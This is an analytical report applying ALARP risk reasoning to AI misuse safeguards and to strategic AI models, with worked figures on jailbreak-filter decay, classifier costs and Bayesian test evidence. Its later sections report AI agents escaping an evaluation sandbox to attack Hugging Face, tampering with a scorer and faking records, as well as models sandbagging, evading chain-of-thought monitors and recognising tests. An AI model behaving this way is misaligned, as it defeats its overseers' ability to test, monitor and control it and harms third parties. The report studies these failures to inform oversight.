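That value is rising quickly. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulated cyber attack, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, finished in just over five hours without human help. The simulated company had no staff defending its network, and a real company might have stopped the attack. But the institute ran the test without the models' usual safeguards, so the result gives some idea of what a criminal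 would gain by getting around them.

### Credit that decays

Safeguard credit, the amount of risk reduction that an assessment attributes to a safeguard, should therefore depend on time. If protection halves at regular intervals, the credit over T months is

Credit = M × e × (h ÷ 0.693) × (1 − 2^(−T/h)).

M is the monthly harm without the safeguard, e is the share of that harm the safeguard stops at first, and h is the half-life, the number of months in which the share halves. (The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.)

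Suppose that misuse of a model would cost £12m a year, or £1m a month, and that a filter stops 90 per cent of it at first. If the filter stayed that effective, it would be worth £10.8m in its first year. If its effectiveness has a half-life of three months, it stops only 45 per cent of misuse after three months and about 6 per cent after twelve. It is then worth £1m × 0.9 × 4.33 × 0.9375, or about £3.7m, in its first year. The three-month half-life is illustrative, and the true figure could be days or years.

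An assessor who uses the constant figure will also undervalue other safeguards. They will think the filter leaves £1.2m of harm when it leaves about £8.3m, so a second safeguard that halved the remaining harm would appear to be worth £600,000 instead of more than £4m.

The developer can restore the filter by finding the new attacks and retraining it. If it does this every month, and the filter returns to 90 per cent each time, the first year's credit rises to about £9.6m. More frequent renewal adds less and less:

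| Renewals in the first year | Credit | Benefit of each extra renewal | Most the developer must spend on each, factor of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | £3.7m | – | – |
| 3 (quarterly) | £7.8m | £1.4m | £14m |
| 11 (monthly) | £9.6m | £230,000 | £2.3m |
| 51 (weekly) | £10.5m | £22,000 | £220,000 |

Renewing the filter is therefore part of the safeguard, and its cost belongs in the ALARP calculation. If each renewal costs £150,000, a simple comparison of costs and benefits justifies monthly renewal but not weekly. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to renew the filter weekly. A developer that dismisses the renewal team after launch loses most of the protection, even if it keeps the filter running.

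### When protection fails all at once

The smooth decline is an average. A filter may stop 90 per cent of misuse until somebody publishes a way around it, and almost none afterwards. If the chance of publication stays constant, at 50 per cent in any three months, the expected credit for the year is still £3.7m. But there is a one in two chance that the filter fails within three months and is worth less than £2.7m, and a one in 16 chance that it lasts the whole year and is worth £10.8m.

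Retraining an unbroken filter every month would then waste money, and the developer would do better to notice and repair each failure quickly. On these numbers, the filter works for 4.3 months on average before it fails. If the developer takes a month to notice and repair each failure, the filter is worth about £8.8m a year in the long run. If the developer takes a week, it is worth about £10.3m a year, with fewer than three repairs a year. Noticing a failure is the hard part, because the filter does not record the harmful requests it fails to recognise, and attackers have good reason not to reveal them.

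The average also doesn't show what attackers do while the filter works. If everyone the filter blocks comes back on the day it fails, it has delayed the harm without preventing any of it.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on its safeguards. Its classifiers are AI systems, usually smaller than the model they protect, that check requests and answers and block those that seem to help with, for example, biological weapons. Testers try to defeat them with jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a given field, so many people can use the same one.

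In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an early system increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in their sample of 5,000. According to *Exstill* (2026), which compares several developers' systems, it reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

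Anthropic then paid people to attack that design again, along with its replacements. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, counted a bypass as serious if it obtained useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

| Design | Testers' queries | Serious bypasses | Bypasses that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Earlier design, retested | 695,000 | 13 | Four, after 27 hours each on average |
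| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | One, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the paid programme |

The second design had about half as many serious bypasses per query as the first. This difference could be due to chance, because if the two designs were equally good, testers would still find two or fewer serious bypasses in the second about a fifth of the time. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

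The final system adds a check that uses very little computing power to monitor the main model's internal activity. The system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the second design and flagged only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

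The lower cost may matter more to the ALARP calculation than the better protection. *Exstill* reports Anthropic's estimate that the new system adds roughly 1 per cent to computing costs. Suppose a developer spends £100m a year on computing and a monthly-renewed filter is worth the £9.6m calculated above. At 23.7 per cent, the filter would cost £23.7m, more than twice its benefit, before counting renewals or annoyed users. The developer could refuse it under a factor of 1 but not under a factor of 3. At 1 per cent, the filter would cost £1m, and the developer could not refuse it under either factor.

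The 1,700 hours do not show how long the protection will last. If discoveries come at random, finding none in that time is consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true rate of about one every 570 hours. At that rate, attackers who together spent 130 hours a month looking would give the filter a half-life of about three months. At 1,300 hours a month, the half-life would be nine days. A model used by millions of people could easily attract that much effort.

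### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, but more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak to defeat the later one. Even so, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

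Those figures concern biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that defeating safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies, who leads the institute's team of testers, attributes the difference to the resources developers have dedicated to protecting some subjects. More capable models were not reliably harder to defeat. A developer therefore should not assume that a safeguard tested on biology protects equally well against fraud or hacking.

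The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in six hours when it tested a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. The half-life example assumed that each renewal restores the filter to 90 per cent, and only a new round of attacks can show whether it did.

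OpenAI also retests its own models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and attacks it again with newer automated tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, although OpenAI chose the tests.

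Hours of expert effort are also becoming a less stable measure. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A task that took an expert seven hours last year may soon take a computer an afternoon, at a cost many more attackers could afford.

### Scores against yesterday's attacks

In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak as about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which implied a cost above $14,200 for each.

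This is good evidence that two developers had neglected defences their competitors already used. However, defeating the other two models may cost less than $14,200. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes that figure as a statistical lower bound for its random search, and an inventive attacker doesn't have to search at random. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyber attacks.

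*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts how many early defences against inputs designed to fool machine-learning systems earned high scores, which stronger attacks later showed were inflated. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same problem with published defences for language models, which failed against attacks adapted to them.

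A score against a fixed list of attacks therefore estimates protection against people who use only that list. To estimate e in the formula, the developer needs testers who know how the safeguard works, can change their methods and earn more if they succeed. Even then, the estimate applies only on the day of the test.

### Three days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with its strongest safeguards yet. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per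 cent of the time.

The 99 per cent figure applies only to that technique, so it is not an estimate of how much misuse the classifier will stop. Anthropic says the original bypass also did little damage to the model's protection, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but it named the models, so others can check the claim.

On that account, the disruption did far more harm than the lost protection. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reports that users went without the model for 19 days. The new classifier then blocked harmless programming requests more often. An ALARP assessment should count both the lost access and the blocked requests.

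Some of these drawbacks shrink as developers refine a safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change in August reduced the number of times Fable 5 handed a biology question to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 per cent fewer mistaken blocks in cyber security, but part of that reduction came from forbidding less, since users may now look for vulnerabilities.

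A developer also needs a way to decide which bypasses to treat as emergencies. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since released the first version of a common scoring framework, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The bypass that led to Fable 5's closure would presumably have scored low on Anthropic's criteria.

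### From attackers' hours to expected harm

Seven hours of expert effort has no obvious value in pounds. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could assign it one. The developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds less than a stated amount, T (here a limit on harm, not the lifetime of a measure), to the harm expected each year from novices attempting a large attack. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

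The developer pays skilled testers to get answers to a representative set of dangerous requests, and records how many they obtain for each hour spent evading the safeguards. Testers whose accounts would have been banned carry on, but the developer adds the time they would have needed to get new accounts. Experts in the type of attack then estimate how many novices attempt it each year, how long each will try before giving up, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much harm a success would do. The product formula for terrorism risk then gives the expected yearly harm.

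Safeguards reduce the risk of a successful attack by wasting attackers' time. If novices need three months with an unprotected assistant to reach a 5 per cent chance of success, and the safeguards delay them by another three months, they reach 5 per cent after six months, by which time many will have given up.

For example, suppose that ten novices try each year and a success would cost £100m. Six give up after one month, three after three months and one after six. Each needs a week to find a jailbreak, which works until the developer closes it:

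| | Chance of success after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 3% | £6m |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 11% | £32m |
| Jailbreaks closed after four weeks | 0.6% | 3.8% | 8.6% | £23.6m |
| Jailbreaks closed after one week | 0% | 2% | 5% | £11m |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds £26m to the yearly harm. If the safeguards are repaired after a week, it adds £5m, so they are worth £21m a year, a figure the developer can use directly in the ALARP calculation. If repairs take four weeks, the safeguards are worth only £8.4m a year. The filter is equally hard to defeat in both cases, but attackers have to defeat it again less often when repairs are slower.

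Clymer and colleagues' argument requires the developer to keep reassessing risk. The developer refuses to release an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, T. After release, testers keep attacking the assistant and search for jailbreaks that other people have published or sold. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed T, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check that a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example figures, risk took three months to pass T, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans.

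### Where the safety case is weakest

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. This works for the testers' skill, since professionals will usually find a jailbreak sooner than a novice would. Choosing a cautious value is harder for the number of attempts, which is the probability of attack in another form. The added harm is proportional to this number. With 30 attempts a year instead of ten, the assistant with weekly repairs would add £15m of harm instead of £5m, which could put it on the wrong side of T.

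The model also assumes that attempts are independent and spread evenly over the year, and the simulation assumes that a published jailbreak does not change their timing. But a published jailbreak would prompt attackers to start at around the same time. If 20 novices started in the week after one appeared, risk could pass T well before three months. Developers should probably test this by adding a surge of attempts to the simulation.

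Sharing jailbreaks also undermines the measurement of effort. The safety case requires testers to be more skilled on average than individual novices, but if jailbreaks spread, the effort everyone needs depends on the most skilled person willing to publish one. Searching the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks is a sensible response, but it won't find those that a small group keeps to itself.

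The one-month limit depends on harm being slow. Clymer and colleagues accept that it would be too long if a jailbreak allowed large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats for future work. Their method is therefore better suited to threats from novices who must spend months in a laboratory than to threats from hackers. An AI model that completes a simulated network attack in five hours leaves almost no time for a repair. For such attacks, the developer would need safeguards that keep working without repair, or would have to limit who can use the capability.

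The argument does not cover an organised group with more than $30,000, or any attacker who turns to another model. The testers' results also apply only if the model behaves the same way in use as in tests.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and that seems right. It is still more useful than the number of testing hours alone, because it shows what else a developer has to know before claiming that seven hours is enough. In the example above, the speed of repair, which the developer can measure and control, changes the value of the safeguards by a factor of 2.5.

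### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The UK AI Security Institute found that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filter. The developer cannot fix weaknesses in these copies because it no longer controls them. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

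In the decay formula, this is the case with no renewals. If misuse cost £12m a year and people used the model for ten years, the total cost would be £120m. If the filter started at 90 per cent effectiveness and had a half-life of three months, which is generous when users can switch it off, its total credit would never exceed £3.9m, about 3 per cent of that cost. With constant credit, its value would be £108m.

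A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore has to make the whole ALARP decision before release. Withholding the weights is the last precaution fully under its control, and its assessment has to cover everything that later users might add to the model. The developer of a hosted model can instead release it, monitor its use and withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June.

Removing dangerous material from the training data might work for longer, because an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge instead of switching off a safeguard. The institute saw early evidence that this can work but was unsure how well it would work in practice. Supporters of open models can also argue that these models help defenders, for example by finding software flaws that owners can then fix. Clymer and colleagues' model can include that benefit, since better-defended targets lower both the attackers'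 chance of success and the harm they do. But somebody has to estimate the benefit, and defenders who are slow to install fixes will get little of it.

### What delay is worth

A safeguard can be worth buying even if testers always defeat it in the end. Every attacker in the table of novices can find a jailbreak within a week, yet weekly repairs reduce the expected harm from £32m to £11m, because most attackers give up before they have spent enough time to find one.

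Making misuse harder does less to stop a determined group, which will put in the extra effort. The safeguard still delays such a group. The UK AI Security Institute calls the period between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it an "adaptation buffer". In its report, the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, even a perfect filter on the leading model would keep a dangerous capability scarce for less than a year.

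Suppose a group is planning a single cyber attack that would do £12m of damage today, and a filter delays it by six months. If companies use that time to fix enough of the flaws it would exploit to halve the damage, the delay saves £6m. If they fix nothing, the group does the same £12m of damage six months later. A developer that claims credit for delaying such a group should be able to say who will use the time, and for what. Often those people work for other organisations and can start only if the developer warns them.

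## Evidence from an AI model that may behave strategically

Clymer and colleagues' safety case for misuse safeguards holds only if the AI model behaves the same way in use as in tests. A strategic model would not meet this condition, because it serves some aim by acting differently when it appears to be tested or watched.

### How a model differs from an outside attacker

Unlike a burglar, who can hide his preparations but has no part in the owner's risk assessment, an AI model supplies most of the evidence about itself. This includes its answers, the record of its actions and often a chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Developers also use models to read these records, because there are too many for people to read.

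Would-be burglars differ in nerve and competence, but all copies of a model have the same weights and therefore much the same dispositions. If one copy would break a rule in a certain situation, most of the others probably would too. Copies can therefore fail together, like layers of protection that share a network, and one copy may be a poor check on another.

A developer has powers over its model that no police force has over a terrorist group. It can put the model in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail, measure its internal activity, retrain it or disconnect it from the internet. The drawback of retraining is that a model that has learned to obey a rule can get the same score as one that has learned to recognise tests of the rule.

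### Three explanations for the same misbehaviour

Suppose that a model deletes the record of a failed test. This may be a malfunction, such as a confusion between two file names. It may be reward-seeking, if training gave the model high marks for passing and deleting the failure looks like a pass. Or it may be goal-directed concealment, in which the model hides something to further an aim beyond the task, such as avoiding retraining. A single deleted file cannot show which explanation is right, but a developer can change the circumstances and see what happens:

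| Explanation | If cheating no longer raises the score | If nobody appears to be watching | What the model hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | No change | No change | Nothing |
| Reward-seeking | Cheating stops | More cheating, if watchers affect the score | Cheating, from whoever or whatever sets the score |
| Goal-directed concealment | Misbehaviour continues if it serves the aim | More misbehaviour, even at some cost to the score | The aim, from anyone who could interfere |

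To help distinguish malfunction, reward-seeking and concealment, a tester could set tasks in which cheating earns no reward, and tell half of the copies of a model that a person will read their records. A malfunctioning model would do equally badly in both groups. A reward-seeking model should stop cheating in both, though perhaps not immediately, because a habit can outlast the reward that created it. If only the copies told about the reader behave well, concealment is the more likely explanation. The evidence for concealment would be stronger if, across many unrelated tasks, those copies also gave up points to avoid discovery.

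Reward-seeking can also be strategic, because a model that cheats only when the scorer cannot see the cheating is responding to whether it is being watched. Like concealment, this makes test results unreliable. But better scoring may fix reward-seeking without fixing concealment, and the two could eventually do different amounts of harm.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should change a developer's mind. Suppose that the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model is strategic, and that a sound model passes a safety test 95 per cent of the time. If a strategic model passes with probability p, then after a pass

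P(strategic | pass) = (0.10 × p) ÷ (0.10 × p + 0.90 × 0.95).

The answer depends on whether a strategic model recognises the test:

| | Strategic model's pass rate | Chance that the model is strategic after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recognises the test | 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Does not recognise it | 30% | 3.4% | 61% |

A developer learns almost nothing when a model passes a test that it recognises as a test, because a strategic model is nearly as likely to pass as a sound one.

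The 10 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has the records to estimate it. But the conclusion about recognised tests would be the same with a different figure. A developer who started at 1 per cent would end at 0.95 per cent, and one who started at 50 per cent would end at 49 per cent.

Running more tests helps less than it might seem. Suppose the developer thinks there is a one in two chance that a strategic model would recognise its tests, and that a strategic model therefore passes 60 per cent of the time on average. If ten tests were independent, passing all of them would lower the chance that the model is strategic from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. But a model that recognises one of these tests will probably recognise the others. If it recognises either all of them or none, ten passes lower the chance only to 3.1 per cent.

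This difference can change what the law would require. Suppose that a strategic model would do £100m of harm in a year, and that cutting it off from the internet would prevent 90 per cent of the harm but cost £5m in delayed work. If the probability that the model is strategic is 3.1 per cent, the restriction has an expected benefit of £2.8m, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £28m on it. If the probability is 0.1 per cent, the expected benefit is about £100,000 and the developer would have to spend only up to about £1m. A developer who treated the tests as independent would therefore refuse a precaution that ALARP requires.

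### When models recognise the test

The best-known experiment on this problem comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Covert actions fell from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent across 26 kinds of test that differed from the model's training.

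Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that part of this thirtyfold improvement came from the models recognising the tests. The models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The models are now old, but few other experiments have changed the awareness itself instead of only counting mentions of it.

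Passing tests has also been a poor guide to behaviour in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for very long tasks and released to a limited number of its own staff. The model misbehaved in ways that the pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. The old tests may have been too short to reveal what a persistent model does after many hours, so the episode does not prove that the model had recognised them as tests.

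### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger failure occurred that July, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym. In these hacking exercises, a model must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards. They escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the main model involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

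OpenAI let outsiders examine the evidence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the models' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They call each running copy of a model an agent.

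The trouble began with faulty exercises. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be broken into in the specified way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for other methods, and some noticed that they could see what other agents were downloading through OpenAI's internal store of software packages. One agent used a folder's name to ask for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

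Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed an automatic scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained this way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to replace the target programs, interfere with the scorer or falsify their records. Some searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer, using login details they had found on the internet. On 11 July, about 700 agents joined the attack.

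Malfunction does not explain this well, because many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then carried on. Reward-seeking fits better. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 referred to helping the group. At least 96 of the 1,300 records contained faked commands, but all the fakes the investigators found were small trials of the technique. All the reasoning they saw about falsifying records was aimed at the scorer.

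There was little evidence that the agents hid their activity from people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. Between three and six agents considered reporting the activity to a human, but none tried.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others information, which is harder to explain as reward-seeking. One agreed to finish early for this purpose although it had a very large budget left. A model that cared only about its own score would have refused, unless it thought it had already lost. Several of these agents did think so, because their records already contained a flag they should not have seen. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. A habit of helping other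 agents is therefore a plausible explanation that does not require a hidden common goal.

The similarity of the copies weakens the investigation. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were also copies of Sol. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They noticed no deliberate deception by Sol but could not rule it out.

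They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to cover both questions and to check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. Without that information, a developer can say it has closed one route, but not that it has made another attack less likely.

### A model whose reasoning reveals less

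Investigators could follow the July attack partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's next flagship model, controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose (sandbagging), it did so undetected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

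According to Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, as quoted by Gizmodo, the model may shorten its reasoning disproportionately when told that a monitor is present. This is a response to being watched, but the shorter reasoning does not show what aim, if any, the response serves.

Forkast reports that in tests of how well models can control their reasoning, the rate rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. It also reports that when testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of what it should have caught.

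Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being strategic, and such a monitor catches a strategic model 11 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a sound one 5 per cent of the time. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance that the model is strategic falls only to 9.4 per cent. A monitor that caught 99 per cent of strategic models would lower it to about 0.1 per cent. These are worst-case figures because Astra was instructed to evade, and nobody has shown that it tries to evade monitors without such an instruction.

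OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks under ordinary conditions, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but a fall in flags can mean less misbehaviour or worse detection. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 80 per cent, it would receive 80 flags. Astra would receive 40 if it misbehaved 50 times and monitors were just as good, but also if it misbehaved 100 times and they caught only 40 per cent. The first explanation is probably closer to the truth, because OpenAI's monitors also check actions, and a model cannot hide that it deleted a file by leaving this out of its reasoning. To confirm this, OpenAI would need to count harmful actions without relying on the chain of thought.

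Some of the lost information may never have been in words. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a new process to do part of its reasoning outside natural language. Several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained that the first news report about it had caused undue alarm. Tomek Korbak, also at OpenAI, was more worried and wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

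### Whether "strategic" claims too much

Sceptics think researchers who use this vocabulary read too much into the data. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming by AI models with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It warns researchers not to repeat the mistakes of the ape research, which included attributing human traits to the animals, relying on anecdotes and lacking a clear theory.

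The July attack partly supports the sceptics. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its report, as saying that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". OpenAI likewise said that the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation. Their tasks were impossible, and words such as "sacrifice" in their reasoning may reflect the human writing they learned from. The most worrying results for Astra came from tests in which somebody had told it to misbehave.

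The sceptics are probably right that nobody has demonstrated a lasting hidden aim in a released model. But a developer can use Bayes' rule without settling what a model intends, because the rule requires only the pass rates. A model that alters its records to get a better score makes those records less reliable, whether or not it has a plan. Hugging Face would also have needed to repair its servers whatever the agents' motives were.

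The sceptics' view still affects what a developer must spend. Suppose a sceptic puts the initial chance of a strategic model at 1 per cent instead of 10. After the same ten passes, the chance is about 0.3 per cent, the internet restriction is worth about £260,000 and the spending limit with a factor of 10 is £2.6m. The developer could then refuse to spend £5m. This is a good argument if goal-directed concealment is the only danger, but the restriction would also have helped against the July agents, whose behaviour looks mostly like reward-seeking. The developer should therefore use the chance that a model causes serious harm for any of the three reasons. After July, a figure as low as 1 per cent is hard to defend for a persistent model with hacking skills.

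### What can support an ALARP claim

In September 2026, OpenAI accepted that it needed a more structured argument. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because complex new behaviour can emerge each time models become more capable.

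A safety case makes its claim "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). If a model may recognise tests, its developer has to show that evidence from one context applies to another. OpenAI's guidelines deal with part of this problem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and must stop if this reaches a level they have set. The automatic graders used in training should not see a model's reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to write what graders like. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the release of a model to staff or customers.

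A limit on test recognition is a good idea, but its value depends on how well recognition is measured. If developers count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, a model that writes less will appear to recognise fewer tests. Astra's shorter reasoning could therefore help it stay below the limit even if it recognises just as many tests as before.

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks the ability to cause harm. If it cannot break into a well-defended network, its aims matter much less. This argument worked for earlier models, but it no longer works for Astra in hacking, because OpenAI accepts that Astra has reached the company's highest danger level there. Sandbagging also weakens the argument for other models, because a model that fails a test may be unable to do the task or may not have tried. A developer can reduce this doubt by training a copy of the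 model to do the task as well as possible. If the copy still fails after serious training, inability is a much better explanation than reluctance.

Evidence from inside the model could replace some of what the chain of thought no longer reveals. Researchers can look for patterns of internal activity that occur when a model recognises a test, suppress them and repeat the test. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and reported in the model's system card that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. In the Bayes example, a successful experiment would make a pass stronger evidence, because the model would no longer recognise the test. But researchers have to find the right pattern, and they cannot easily check that they have found all of it.

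Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that OpenAI uses to inspect a model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors, or £20m a year on £100m of computing. If there is a 3.1 per cent chance of a strategic model that would do £100m of harm, even perfect monitoring would be worth only £3.1m against that danger. A developer would have to pay for the monitoring if the disproportion factor were 10, but not if it were 3. The monitoring also catches malfunctions and reward-seeking, which would raise its value, perhaps by a lot.

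Developers can train the classifiers on models told to deceive, but they have no confirmed examples of a model that has hidden a lasting aim of its own. Nobody knows whether the internal activity would look the same in both cases.

Limits on a model's access provide the strongest support because they do not rely on its cooperation. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment here means training a model to act as its developer intends. OpenAI isolates each task in a virtual machine and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

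Such limits still depend on the model not finding a gap. In July, the gap was a software store that the agents had permission to use. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet through a flaw in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models search for gaps. This is sensible because they find flaws that people miss, but a strategic model might leave some unreported. A developer should therefore also have people, older models and other companies' models search, and plant a few known gaps to see whether the models report them.

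The speed of the response also matters. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light, and should pause the work if they cannot dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent found a way to read files on the company's servers at about 04:40, the largest number of agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00, and one became able to run its own programs there at about 16:00. A response within an hour would have come before most of the damage if a monitor had noticed the first step.

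Incident records are the remaining source of evidence. Their advantage is that they show what models do in situations developers did not plan, but they are easy to miscount. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model and were in contact with each other, so they are closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often such attacks happen.

If a model completed 54,000 independent tasks without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000 tasks, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a developer that ran a million tasks a day could expect about 55 serious incidents a day. The uncertainty is greater than this, because simulated tasks may not include the circumstances that lead copies of the model to misbehave together.

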